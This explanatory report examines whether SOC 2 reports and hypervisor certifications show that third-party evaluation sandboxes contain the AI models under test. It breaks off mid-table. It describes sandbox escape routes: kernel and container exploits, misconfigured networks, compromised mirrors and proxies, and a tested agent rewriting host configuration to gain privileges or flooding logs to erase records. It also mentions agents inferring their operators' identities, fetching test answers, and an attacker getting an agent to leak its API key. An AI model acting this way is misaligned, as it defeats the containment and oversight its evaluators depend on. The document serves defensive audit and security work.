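# Audit evidence that third-party evaluation sandboxes isolate the AI models under test

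## What it means for a sandbox to isolate a tested model

An evaluation sandbox is a computing environment for running and confining the actions of an AI model under test. Testers need one because a model working on a cybersecurity task, for example, writes shell commands and programs that some machine has to execute, and nobody knows beforehand exactly what they will do. The organisation running the test therefore makes an isolation claim, which is a promise to the model's developer, and implicitly to everyone else with a server on the internet, that the model cannot reach the host or anything else outside the sandbox except by permitted routes. The people who rely on this claim can rarely inspect the machines themselves, so they look to audit reports, certificates, test results and logs. The value of each depends on which part of the claim it concerns.

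### The parties, and why safeguards come off

A typical test involves four parties. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model, and an outside evaluator tests it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research and Irregular among the independent evaluators. Governments have also set up their own, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents machines to the evaluator. In the reports discussed here, the auditor is an independent accounting firm that examines the security measures of the evaluator or the cloud provider and gives an opinion on them. Developers also run such tests in-house, acting as their own evaluators.

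The model in the sandbox is often less restrained than the one the public uses. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and it usually runs behind classifiers, separate filters that block certain inputs and outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these guardrails can obscure the full extent of a model's capabilities. An evaluator who records a refusal learns little about whether the model could have done the task. Developers can therefore supply a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, or switch the classifiers off. A cyber evaluation asks the model to attack a target, and without guardrails that might have stopped an attack on a real server, the evaluator has to rely more on the sandbox to prevent one.

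### The layers, from the tool call outwards

When a language model writes a request to run a command (a tool call), a program outside the sandbox reads the request and sends the command in. Many evaluators use Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, for this. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the separation as a security feature, since every command comes from outside, and adds that sandboxed agents might one day use injection attacks to reach Inspect's own Python code. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for this part of Inspect, a tool's code still runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it passes through the sandbox interface runs inside the sandbox. A web-search tool can therefore reach the internet even when the sandbox has no network access.

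The next layer is usually a container, an isolated group of processes that normally shares its kernel with the machine it runs on. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and code that takes it over controls everything running on it. Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the kernel. In an ordinary container, those calls go straight to the shared kernel, so one exploitable flaw there can be enough to escape the container. AISI advises against relying on running the model's commands as an unprivileged user, because a capable model may obtain root, the account with full privileges, within its container.

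A virtual machine adds a kernel of its own, the guest kernel. Underneath it, a hypervisor separates virtual machines from each other and from the physical machine. There are intermediate designs too. Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations, offers several, and METR's *Isolation Levels* sets out which kernel the agent's system calls reach under each. (A node, in the table, is the machine in the cluster on which the sandbox runs, and several sandboxes share one.)

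| What the sandbox runs on | What handles the agent's system calls | Where a model stands after taking that over |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The node's kernel | On the node, beside other sandboxes |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel running as an ordinary program on the node | In that program, with the node's kernel still ahead |
| Nitro Sandbox | Its own guest kernel, in a small virtual machine on AWS's Nitro hypervisor | Inside the small virtual machine |
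| Kata | Its own guest kernel, in a small virtual machine | Inside the small virtual machine |

The word "host" has no fixed meaning. A container's host is the node it runs on, but a node rented from a cloud provider is usually a virtual machine itself, whose host is a physical server in the provider's data centre. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* describes an arrangement with one more layer, in which small virtual machines run inside a "host VM" that is itself a guest of another hypervisor. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a benchmark of container breakouts, deliberately nests each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so that a model that escapes the container still has no access to real infrastructure.

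Suppose a model breaks out of a container into the evaluator's own virtual machine. This may be serious, since other tests or useful credentials may be there. But the model has not touched the hypervisor, so all of a certificate's claims about the hypervisor can still be true. The statement "the model did not reach the host" can also be true of the physical server but false of the node, so anyone making it has to say which layer they mean.

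The boundary around a virtual machine includes more than the hypervisor. METR's *Security*, which describes Hawk's architecture, notes that for Nitro Sandboxes two helper programs on the node run as root and parse what the guest sends. A flaw in either program could let a model escape even if the hypervisor has no flaw. The layers of isolation can also differ between two parts of the same test. None of Hawk's hardened runtimes can pass a graphics processor through to the sandbox, so a component that needs one runs as an ordinary container with no separate kernel, if the person who configures the test allows it.

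Cloud management accounts are separate from this stack, and anyone with the right credentials can use the provider's control interface to create machines, read storage or rewrite network rules without exploiting the hypervisor. Cloud machines commonly get such credentials from a metadata service at a fixed internal address, which makes that address an obvious target. METR blocks access to that address from Hawk's sandboxes and keeps the keys for calling the model out of them. A trusted process outside the sandbox, called the "runner", calls the model through a proxy, using a short-lived user token and never a model provider's key. A separate broker issues the runner AWS credentials tied to a single job. A sandbox can still contain revealing information even if it holds no credentials. In an experiment by AISI, an agent with no access to outside networks except through internal proxies to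 language models identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the cloud infrastructure.

The last layer is egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox can by default reach only the cluster's name-lookup service and the other containers of its own test. Any further access requires opting in. At the stricter setting, Hawk's own proxy carries the traffic to named websites and by default accepts little beyond requests to fetch something, with a body of at most one byte. METR acknowledges that a web address or a header can still carry data out. These network rules don't cover tools that run on the model provider's infrastructure, such as built-in web search, so METR advises treating the use of such a tool as granting network access.

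### Four events that people call escapes

The word "escape" has at least four meanings. In the narrow sense, a model escapes when it exploits a flaw in the kernel, the container software or the hypervisor to get through a barrier that was in place and correctly set up.

A model needs far less skill to use a path that somebody left open by mistake than to defeat a security barrier. For example, the test machine may have an internet connection that its operators believed they had disabled, or the container may have access to the Docker socket, the control channel for starting new containers with any privileges. AISI's benchmark includes both common misconfigurations and kernel exploits.

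Third, the model could exploit a service that the sandbox is allowed to reach. For instance, many tests need software packages, which a local mirror supplies. The model's request to the mirror is permitted, but if the mirror has a vulnerability, the model can take it over and use whatever access the mirror has.

Finally, a model may misuse access that the evaluator granted on purpose, without any barrier failing. For example, a model given open internet access for a legitimate reason might contact strangers or attack a website outside the exercise. METR writes that isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does", and therefore recommends live human approval of tool calls for high-risk runs.

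ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that the last three all occurred in the summer of 2026. They are not always easy to tell apart. For example, a list of permitted websites drawn up for software updates might also allow access to a code-hosting site that happens to contain the test answers. If the model gets the answers there, it has either used an opening left by mistake or misused one it was granted, depending on what the evaluator intended. Without a written list of permitted routes and their purposes, it may be impossible to determine which.

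### The isolation claim in five parts

A sandbox isolates a tested model if the model cannot reach the host, or anything else outside the sandbox, except by permitted routes. Audit evidence supports a claim of isolation only if five separate things are true.

*Scope* is the requirement that the audited system include the sandbox. Checking this often takes work. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers a system named "Production Inspect Action Platform" as of 1 August 2025, and a reader has to establish whether that system includes the containers where an agent's commands run. Platforms also change, and one platform can use several kinds of sandbox. Hawk can send work to Docker on a local machine or to an outside service such as Modal, and METR warns that the network guarantees it describes for its default, a Kubernetes cluster, do not apply to these alternatives.

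*Mechanism* means that the boundary withstands the specific model under test. A test showing that a container held last year's model doesn't show that it will hold a newer one, and AISI found that models broke out more often when they were larger or could use more computation on the attempt. Results for a released model also may not apply to its helpful-only version, because the released model may have stayed contained partly because it refused to try to break out.

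*Configuration* is the match between what runs and what the design describes. When a test author supplies no configuration file, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. A custom file replaces the generated one entirely, so if an author writes one merely to set a memory limit and omits the network line, Docker's default applies and the model has outbound internet access. At Hawk's default level, "standard", a container that a task author defines without naming a runtime gets no separate kernel unless the operator has set one as the default. METR tells users to check the final settings before assuming that gVisor is in use. METR says that at the "strict" level, Hawk refuses to start a run if any of the level's controls is unavailable. This removes some of the risk, but an auditor still has to establish which level a given run used.

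*Connected services* is the condition that everything the sandbox is allowed to reach is itself secure. This covers package mirrors and also the components that enforce isolation. For example, Hawk's egress proxy can hold credentials for the sites it contacts on the sandbox's behalf. Where the proxy runs under gVisor, it shares nodes with the sandboxes of other tests, and METR acknowledges that anyone who takes over the proxy's node can read those credentials. Each permitted route therefore adds a system whose security the evaluator has to vouch for, even though another organisation sometimes runs it.

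*Continuity* requires that the first four hold in every run and that someone would notice a breach. Evaluators launch thousands of tests with different task files and staff, so evidence about one run covers very little. An early lapse can also undermine later runs. AISI describes how an agent with write access to a shared directory on the host could rewrite the configuration file so that future tests start with more privileges than intended. Inspect now blocks this kind of writable sharing unless the author explicitly allows it. A breach may also go unnoticed, as METR describes its egress proxy's request log as "best effort" and says it can lose records.

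Three of the four events each falsify one part of the isolation claim. A broken boundary falsifies the claim about the mechanism, a path left open by mistake falsifies the claim about configuration, and an exploited service falsifies the claim about connected services. Misuse of granted access falsifies none of them, because the model stayed on permitted routes. A third party may still have suffered harm, so an evaluator's honest report of "no escape" doesn't establish that the run was harmless.

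### What auditors attest, and the suspect inside

Auditors use some everyday words in a narrower sense. A control is a measure that an organisation says it takes to meet a stated objective, such as reviewing staff access every quarter. In an attestation, an independent accountant gives an opinion on statements made by the organisation's management. A certification is a body's finding that a product or an organisation meets a published standard, in a stated configuration or scope. A SOC 2 report is an attestation about a service organisation's controls, judged against criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). People often confuse attestations with certifications. METR's *Our approach to security* (2026) refers to the organisation's "SOC 2 Type I certification", though the document is an attestation report. In that report, the auditor considers whether the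 controls in management's description were suitably designed to provide "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute degree of confidence, that METR would achieve its service commitments and system requirements. Those commitments are what METR has promised its customers, so the report's value as evidence of isolation depends heavily on whether METR promised to contain a model. An audit may also exclude a supplier's controls, such as those of the cloud provider, which auditors call a carve-out.

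Most such audits are designed around an outside attacker who wants to get in. Discussions of the dangers specific to AI evaluation mostly take the same approach. Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven categories of risk in third-party testing: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. In all seven, the threat comes from people, and what needs protecting is the model or access to it. These risks are real, and the usual controls (strong logins, narrow permissions, monitoring for intrusions) address them sensibly.

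An isolation claim says that the tested model cannot get out of the sandbox. The model is already inside, running commands with the evaluator's permission. Ordinary audits cover insider threats, but the insiders are employees, who can lose their accounts and their jobs. Software engineers have long experience of confining programs they do not trust, and cloud providers build hypervisors on the assumption that a customer may be hostile. AISI calls confining untrusted programs a mature problem but argues that AI agents pose an awkward version of it, because a useful test needs broad access to tools and nobody can predict well which tools the model will use, or for what purpose.

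Treating the tested model as a possible attacker inside the sandbox changes small details of the design. When a Hawk deployment blocks a model from using the provider's web search, the error message omits the name of the setting that would allow it, because the model under evaluation may read the message. METR also tells its engineers to assume that a task's code can bypass every check in the runner, and has the cluster itself enforce the rules on what may start. The tested model can also interfere with logging, which an ordinary audit would count as a control against intruders. The archive that stores Hawk's proxy log drops its oldest lines once its buffer is full, and METR notes that a sandbox can push lines out by flooding the log.

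## What a SOC 2 report does and does not attest

Companies that hold other people's data commonly give customers a SOC 2 report as evidence of good security. An independent accountant signs the report, but the organisation's management writes most of it, including the promises against which the accountant judges the controls. This suits a payroll company, whose customers all want roughly the same promises. But an evaluation sandbox can receive a clean report that doesn't cover isolation if management never promised it.

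### From management's description to the auditor's opinion

AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out the standards for judging controls. METR's auditor used a later edition, which revised the explanatory notes under each criterion. EY warned in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) that organisations might have to change their controls and disclosures because of the revisions. The criteria discussed below are worded the same in METR's report as in the 2020 text.

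Management first describes the system's infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures. The AICPA has nine criteria for this description. According to *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), a note from the accounting firm Plante Moran, these criteria require management to disclose two things that earlier rules did not: its principal service commitments and system requirements, and any system incidents.

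A service commitment is a declaration by management to customers about how the system will perform, usually made in a contract, a service-level agreement or a public statement such as a privacy notice. It may apply to every customer or be tailored to one. System requirements specify how the system must function for the organisation to keep its commitments and follow the relevant laws and industry guidelines.

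Management then chooses which of five categories the auditor will examine: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. If it chooses only security, the auditor applies the "common criteria", numbered CC1.1 to CC9.2, which range from staff integrity to supplier management. Management lists its own controls under each criterion. Under CC1.1, for example, METR lists background checks on new employees.

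Management can't normally leave out a criterion from a chosen category, since the auditor usually has to address all of them. It has much more freedom to choose the controls for meeting each one. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under the criteria, such as network segmentation or penetration testing, but nobody has to assess whether an organisation has addressed every point.

The auditor then gives an opinion on the description and the controls. Many of the criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", which in a SOC 2 examination means the organisation's commitments and system requirements. The AICPA illustrates this with CC6.4, which covers physical access to buildings and equipment. An organisation satisfies CC6.4 by restricting access as much as its commitments require, so the criterion sets no universal standard for how strong the doors must be.

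The controls required under the criteria that matter for a sandbox also depend on what the evaluator promised. To receive a clean opinion, an evaluator that promised to block every unapproved connection from a tested model would need controls that do so, while one that promised only to keep strangers away from customer data could receive a clean opinion under the same criteria without them.

### One date or a whole period

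A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a specified period and describes the tests and their results in detail.

METR's firewall control, for example, is to review the rules at least once a year and track any required changes to completion. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether such a review, if METR carried it out, would help METR keep its commitments. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would want to see the record of the review and evidence that someone made the changes. The auditor would report a missing review as an exception, meaning that the control did not work as described. When a control operates hundreds of times a year, such as the approval of software changes, auditors usually check a sample of cases, so they may miss failures in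 the rest.

Some AI companies have gone through the longer examination. In *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, Goodfire reports an audit with "no exceptions identified". Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models and is not an outside evaluator. It offers the full report on request and publishes a shorter SOC 3 report, which gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the detailed tests. The public can therefore learn that the audit went well, but not what the auditor tested.

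METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report covering only the security category, as of 1 August 2025. Insight Assurance, an accounting firm in Tampa, signed it on 16 December 2025. One line near the end refers to an examination "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which is Type 2 wording applied to a single day, but the opinion is clearly Type 1.

Insight Assurance concluded that METR's description presents, in accordance with the AICPA's criteria, the system that METR had designed and implemented by 1 August. This has some value because an outsider looked for more than a set of plans. Insight Assurance also concluded that the controls were suitably designed to provide reasonable assurance that METR would keep its commitments, if METR's controls operated effectively on that date and AWS applied the controls METR assumed. The auditor did not conclude that either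 condition held.

The system also changed before the auditor signed the report. In a note on changes after 1 August, METR writes that it had been switching its main internal service from the older Vivaria to Inspect Action. The examined platform was already called Inspect Action, but its data stores on the examination date included a Vivaria database. A developer reading the report in 2026 therefore has an opinion on the design of a platform that was in the middle of a migration.

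No later public report fills this gap. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published in February, and its security update of 31 August (METR, 2026) mention only its Type I report. METR's list of posts up to 5 November 2026 includes no announcement of a Type II report. METR could still have one that it shares privately, since organisations often give these reports only to customers and partners.

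### What METR included and what it promised

The platform in METR's report consists of the interfaces staff use to submit evaluations, the Kubernetes-based "evaluation runners", several data stores, a proxy called Middleman that passes requests to AI models, and a web viewer for results. The supporting systems for deploying software, managing secrets and raising alerts are also in scope. METR excludes "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts".

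METR probably uses "developer sandbox" in the ordinary software sense, an engineer's private area for trying out code, so this exclusion probably doesn't cover the evaluation sandboxes in which tested models run. But METR doesn't list the evaluation sandboxes among the included components either. The runner is included, but it works from outside the sandbox, so its inclusion doesn't establish that the sandbox is included too.

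The best evidence that the sandboxes are in scope is the description's statement that the platform runs evaluations in "secure, sandboxed environments". The infrastructure table also lists the managed Kubernetes service on which such sandboxes would run. However, neither that table nor the software table, which lists Slack and a password manager, includes a sandbox runtime such as gVisor or Kata, or a proxy for outgoing traffic. A reader can reasonably conclude that the sandboxes belong to the examined system, but cannot tell from this document how METR built them in August 2025.

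METR then lists six security commitments. It promises:

- access rules that keep users from information they don't need for their role
- intrusion detection against attacks from "users outside the boundaries of the system"
- regular vulnerability scans, and penetration tests of the production environment
- procedures for handling and notifying people of security incidents
- encryption of customer data in storage and in transit
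- data retention and disposal

None of these is a promise to contain a tested model. METR introduces them with "include, but are not limited to", so there may be others. One of its controls requires it to communicate security commitments to customers in written agreements, and a developer might have negotiated a containment clause in its own contract. In AICPA terms, that would be a commitment to an individual customer. A reader of the published report cannot tell whether such a clause exists or whether the auditor considered it.

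An incident in early 2026 shows what can happen outside a boundary like this one. According to METR's August update, a researcher had deliberately put a personal cloud machine running AI agents on the internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the application silently disabled the login. In March an attacker found the machine, got an agent to reveal the key it used to call publicly available AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

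METR says its staff didn't notice the theft because they were used to heavy usage and spurious errors, both of which large evaluations produce. Its dashboard also didn't show rate-limited requests to everyone, and METR received no bill because it wasn't paying for the credits. The key belonged to METR, but the machine was a personal one and almost certainly outside the audited platform, so the theft doesn't contradict the auditor's opinion. A developer couldn't have learned from even an unqualified opinion on the platform that researchers were keeping working credentials on machines elsewhere.

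### Amazon's share of the stack

An organisation that rents computers from a supplier has to decide how to treat the supplier's controls. The Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) describes the two options. Under the inclusive method, management includes the supplier's services in its description, and the auditor examines the relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, management only has to identify the types of control it assumes the supplier has.

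METR carved AWS out of its audit, as most AWS customers presumably do, since few could get Amazon to take part. METR lists two assumptions about AWS, that it maintains the physical security of its data centres and that it destroys old equipment that hosted the production system. METR does not list an assumption that AWS isolates each customer's virtual machines from other customers' machines or from the underlying physical server.

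This list is thin even for a report about unauthorised access to METR's data. It omits hypervisor isolation, and a hostile customer on the same machine who broke through the hypervisor could read that data. Hypervisor isolation is essential to a claim about containing a model, because METR's sandboxes run on Amazon's machines whichever runtime it uses. With the Nitro runtime described earlier, Amazon's hypervisor is the barrier between the model and the node.

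METR receives and reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report every year, so evidence about the hypervisor may exist in that report or in a certificate. But Insight Assurance didn't examine any such evidence, and METR's list includes no instruction to look for it.

In the description, METR also makes AWS responsible for designing and configuring METR's system architecture within AWS. Read literally, this would put AWS in charge of network rules that a customer normally sets. Neither of the two listed assumptions includes that duty. The sentence may be careless drafting, but anyone relying on the report as evidence of isolation would need METR to explain who configures the network.

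The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination covers an organisation's whole cybersecurity programme and has no carve-out. Management is responsible for every control in the programme, even those a supplier operates. The report is also suitable for general readers, whereas a SOC 2 report is for parties who already understand the system. However, the examination still measures the programme against objectives that management sets, so an evaluator could complete it without mentioning the tested model.

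METR also states that it can keep its commitments without its customers having any controls of their own. This is plausible for the six promises above, but it would be harder to maintain for isolation because model providers run web-search tools on their own servers. To promise isolation, METR would have to make sure these tools were off or list switching them off as the developer's responsibility.

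### Reading the controls with the model as the attacker

Six of the AICPA's criteria come close to isolation. The table gives each in short form, with the nearest control that METR lists.

| Criterion | What the organisation has to do | METR's nearest control |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Protect information assets with access-control software, infrastructure and architecture | Segment the network to prevent unauthorised access to customer data |
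| CC6.6 | Protect against threats from outside the system's boundaries | Use firewalls against unauthorised access and review their rules at least annually |
| CC6.7 | Restrict the sending, moving and removal of information to authorised users and processes | Encrypt confidential data sent over public networks |
| CC6.8 | Prevent or detect unauthorised or malicious software, and act on it | Run anti-malware tools where attacks are common |
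| CC7.1 | Detect configuration changes that create vulnerabilities, and exposure to newly discovered ones | Deploy configurations consistently and scan continuously for vulnerabilities |
| CC8.1 | Authorise, test and approve changes | Require review and approval before changes reach production |

Segmentation under CC6.1 looks the most promising. The AICPA's point of focus is that unrelated parts of a system should be isolated from each other, which would cover a sandbox and the platform around it. METR states a narrower purpose, "to prevent unauthorized access to customer data". A network could achieve this and still let a sandbox connect to any website, as long as the connection gave it no access to customer data.

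CC6.6 concerns threats from outside, and METR's controls under it address them with encrypted remote access for employees, intrusion detection and firewalls. In its description of the network, METR explains that the only way in is through designated web addresses, which users can reach only after connecting to its private network, but it doesn't describe the ways out. METR's firewalls may also have filtered outbound traffic in August 2025, but METR didn't list such filtering as a control, so the auditor had no stated egress rule to assess.

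CC6.7 is the criterion that fits egress best. It covers information leaving the system and applies to authorised "processes" as well as people, so a program started by a tested model would fall within it. METR lists three controls under this criterion: encrypting portable devices, managing mobile devices centrally and using secure protocols for sensitive data on public networks. These protect data on a stolen laptop or in an intercepted message, but a model could send confidential task files to a stranger's server over an encrypted connection without violating any of them.

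CC6.8, the criterion on malicious software, is a poor fit for cyber evaluations. The agent is supposed to write and run attack code inside the sandbox, so a tool that deleted the code would ruin the test. METR promises anti-malware tools on "relevant systems", which probably excludes the sandboxes and probably should. The criterion would be useful for the machines around a sandbox, where attack code should never appear, but METR doesn't distinguish them from the sandboxes in its list.

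Configuration and change management controls offer more evidence of isolation. METR requires someone other than the author to approve a change, and the version-control system keeps a permanent record of it. If the sandbox's default network rules are in that system, an engineer can't weaken them alone without leaving a trace. But the control may not cover the task files that set network access for individual tests. It applies to changes to "software and infrastructure components of the service", and METR's text doesn't specify whether a researcher's task file counts as such a component. If it doesn't, the setting that lets a model onto the internet might not be reviewed by anyone.

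METR's commitments include penetration tests, and the AICPA mentions them as a point of focus under CC4.1, which requires an organisation to check that its controls are working. But METR's list of controls has none for carrying them out. Under CC4.1 it lists annual self-assessments, annual risk assessments, supplier reviews and vulnerability scans. The scanning control appears under eight different criteria, but a scanner looks for known weaknesses and can't replace a person trying to break in.

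METR almost certainly has such tests done. In February 2026 it wrote that it conducts security testing and audits at least annually, and in August it reported hiring Calif, a security consultancy, for additional red-teaming (staged attacks). But the SOC 2 report doesn't show who performed any test, where the testers started from, or whether anyone has tried to get out of a sandbox.

No control on the list treats the tested model as a possible attacker or limits what a sandbox may send out. METR's annual risk assessment may have included the model as a threat, since METR commits to identifying threats from technological change, but the report doesn't contain the risk register.

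METR didn't write the SOC 2 report to prove containment, so it would be unfair to call it a failed proof. The measures that METR says contributed to the report, such as hardware login keys, approved devices and limits on who can view which transcripts, protect the confidential information that developers share. The auditor warns in the report that the description is meant to meet the common needs of a broad range of users and may omit aspects that matter to a particular user. Separately, METR said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. That statement bears more directly on containment than anything in the SOC 2 report, but it is METR's own preliminary finding, and no auditor has given an opinion on it.

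### Why a developer should still want one

A sandbox's isolation depends on the security of the organisation that runs it, since anyone with stolen cloud credentials could undo its network rules. To address this risk, METR reviews access to the platform every quarter, gives people only the permissions their jobs require and aims to remove a departing employee's access within three days. An outside accountant has considered whether the design of these controls makes sense, which is better evidence than METR's word alone.

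Patching matters too, because many known kernel exploits stop working after an update. Under METR's description, critical patches are due within three days of identification and other security patches within seven. A Type 1 report doesn't show whether METR met those deadlines, but a developer who reads it knows what evidence to ask for.

If a model escapes the sandbox, the evaluator has to notice, preserve the records and tell the people affected. METR has an incident response plan that it tests annually, and it keeps certain threat-detection logs for at least a year. An evaluator with excellent sandboxes but no such plan might handle an escape worse than one with mediocre sandboxes and a practised team.

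Outsiders are also a real threat. METR reports that in May 2026, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed its public systems, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick staff, making heavy use of AI agents. During the same weeks, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool, and a bug could have let outsiders use it to reach unpublished evaluation data. Some of this data came from sensitive models and shouldn't have been in the database. METR learned of the bug from an independent researcher and found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. It now keeps its public applications in a separate environment.

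For a developer, stolen access to a model without safeguards could be worse than a brief escape from a sandbox, because a malicious person would control the model. SOC 2 reports ordinarily cover access, change control and incident response, which are directly relevant to that risk. The case for SOC 2 is therefore strong, provided the developer treats the report as evidence about the evaluator's organisation and asks for separate evidence about the sandbox.

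### Guidance written for AI audits

Newer, AI-specific guidance might supply the missing questions. One example is *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security frameworks. The guidelines are for auditors of companies that develop and distribute models, so they concern outside evaluators only indirectly, though developers also run dangerous tests in-house.

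For independent assessments, the guidelines advise auditors to obtain attestation reports, with SOC 2 Type II as the first example, and to confirm that the scope includes training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. The scope check is sound advice, but the list omits evaluation environments, so an auditor could complete the check without asking where the company tests its most dangerous models.

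The guidelines also have a control called "Agents Security Boundaries". The auditor first determines whether the model can act as an agent and inspects its internal safety mechanisms, such as refusals and output filtering, which the Cloud Security Alliance calls the first line of enforcement. Treating them that way may be reasonable for a released product, but in a dangerous-capability test the evaluator has often removed them on purpose, and the boundary has to hold without them.

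Two procedures elsewhere in the document would transfer well to sandboxes. In the first, auditors inspect the files that define a Kubernetes cluster, including its network policies, to confirm that secure settings apply automatically. In the second, they check a company's model inventory against independent records, such as training logs, before sampling models, in case the inventory is incomplete.

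### Writing isolation into a Type 2 report

Nothing in the AICPA's rules prevents an evaluator from promising isolation. The security category covers the misuse of software and the unauthorised removal of information, and the criteria on egress, configuration and monitoring are broad enough for a hostile program inside the system. The evaluator would need to add a commitment, list controls that serve it and let an auditor test those controls over several months. The following drafts are illustrations and do not come from any published report. The commitment might read:

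A commitment might read, "Commands from a tested model run only in an evaluation sandbox. From there, the model cannot reach the machine that runs the sandbox, the cloud management interfaces or any network address, except by routes we have approved in writing for that test."

Precision matters here, because an auditor can only test what management has written. A promise to use "secure, sandboxed environments" is nearly impossible to break, since any container could qualify. The draft above can fail in ways that an auditor would recognise. One control to support it would deal with the settings of each run:

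> In this illustration of control A, the platform compares the final sandbox settings with the approved routes before each run. These settings include the runtime, network rules, shared directories and credentials. The platform blocks any run whose settings differ, unless a security officer who did not write the test approves the difference. It stores the settings and the decision where the sandbox cannot alter them.

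Management could list this control under CC6.1, CC6.7 and CC8.1. To test it, the auditor would need a complete list of runs. The evaluator's database might omit a run that somebody started by hand, so the auditor would compare it with the cluster's record of every container launched. The auditor could then examine the stored settings for a sample of runs, and submit a harmless run with a forbidden network connection to see whether the platform blocks it. A run with an open connection and no approval would be an exception, which the auditor would describe in the report the developer receives.

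Control A can only show that the settings matched the plan. The barrier might still leak with the right settings, so another control has to involve somebody trying to get out:

> *Illustration of control B.* A tester from outside the platform team attempts a documented set of escapes and outbound connections at least monthly, and before the first run after any change to the sandbox runtime, the machines it runs on, the egress proxy or a permitted service. The tester starts with full privileges inside a production sandbox. If an attempt succeeds, we suspend runs on that configuration until the same attempt fails.

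This testing would fit under CC4.1 and CC7.1. The auditor would compare the test dates with the change log, read the results and check that runs stopped after a failure. If the evaluator replaced the egress proxy in March and ran models for two weeks before testing the new one, that would be an exception even if the proxy turned out to be sound.

If AWS remained carved out, the evaluator would also have to add to its list of assumptions about suppliers that AWS separates virtual machines from each other and from the physical server, and then obtain evidence of this from AWS. Developers would be listed as responsible for disabling any tools on their own servers that could let the model bypass the sandbox.

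Such a report would provide much better evidence on scope, configuration and continuity than METR's does now. It would help less with the mechanism. The auditor could confirm that a competent tester attempted forty known escapes every month and that all of them failed, but an accountant has no special insight into whether next month's model will find a new one. Management might also keep the set of attempts easy. Publishing the set would discourage this, but it would also reveal to future models what the testers look for.

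A developer that cares most about particular attacks might prefer another kind of engagement under the AICPA's rules, called agreed-upon procedures. The parties specify exactly what the practitioner should do, and the practitioner reports the results without giving an opinion. A developer and an evaluator could agree on twenty connection attempts from a sandbox with the same settings as the coming test. The developer would then have to judge for itself whether the twenty results justified handing over the model.

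## What certification of a hypervisor or cloud platform establishes

METR's auditor did not examine Amazon's controls, including whatever separates METR's virtual machines from Amazon's physical servers. A product certificate for the hypervisor is one way to fill such a gap. A government body issues the certificate after a laboratory has inspected and attacked the software. This is more direct evidence about isolation than a SOC 2 report, because the laboratory treats software inside a virtual machine as a possible attacker. But the certificate covers only one version of the hypervisor in one configuration, and not the containers, task settings and cloud accounts that also confine a tested model.

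### How a hypervisor gets a certificate

The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, are international rules for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats to it, the protections the vendor claims and the conditions in which customers are supposed to run it. A licensed laboratory examines the product against this document. A national certification body then checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

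As with a SOC 2 report, whoever writes the claims has a lot of influence over the result. A protection profile limits that influence by setting standard requirements for one type of product, and a vendor that claims conformance has to accept all the mandatory ones. The US profile for hypervisors is the *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2025) from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the country's Common Criteria scheme.

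VMware ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies run in their own data centres, has been evaluated both with and without a profile. NIAP's *VMware ESXi 8.0 Update 3e Validation Report* (2025) covers an evaluation against the American profile. The vendor's *VMware ESXi 8.0 Update 3e Security Target* claims version 1.1 of that profile, from 2021, because version 2.0 came out eight days after the validation report. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2026) certified ESXi 8.0g without a profile. Broadcom, which owns VMware, chose the requirements itself in its *Security Target for VMware ESXi 8.0g* (2026), although several have the same names as NIAP's.

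BSI certified the product at Evaluation Assurance Level 4 out of 7. The level indicates how closely the laboratory examined the product, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean more protections. At level 4, the laboratory studies the product's internal design as well as its manuals. But under the worldwide recognition agreement, other countries accept BSI's result only up to level 2, plus the part on fixing flaws. An evaluator outside Europe that cites the certificate may therefore be citing more assurance than its own government officially recognises.

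### The requirements on separation

The threats in NIAP's profile include a malicious process that uses a virtual machine to compromise the hypervisor or the machine it runs on. The profile assumes that users are not hostile, but it still covers malicious programs because they could act as the user. A model under test fits this description well because it runs commands with privileges that a trusted person gave it.

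The table shows the requirements in version 2.0 that are most relevant to whether a guest (a virtual machine and the software in it) can reach the host or other guests. A hypercall is a request that a guest makes directly to the hypervisor.

| Requirement | What the product has to do | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| FPT_VIV_EXT.1, isolation from virtual machines | Stop guest software from disrupting the hypervisor, the platform or other guests, or running highly privileged platform code on its own | Checks the vendor's explanation |
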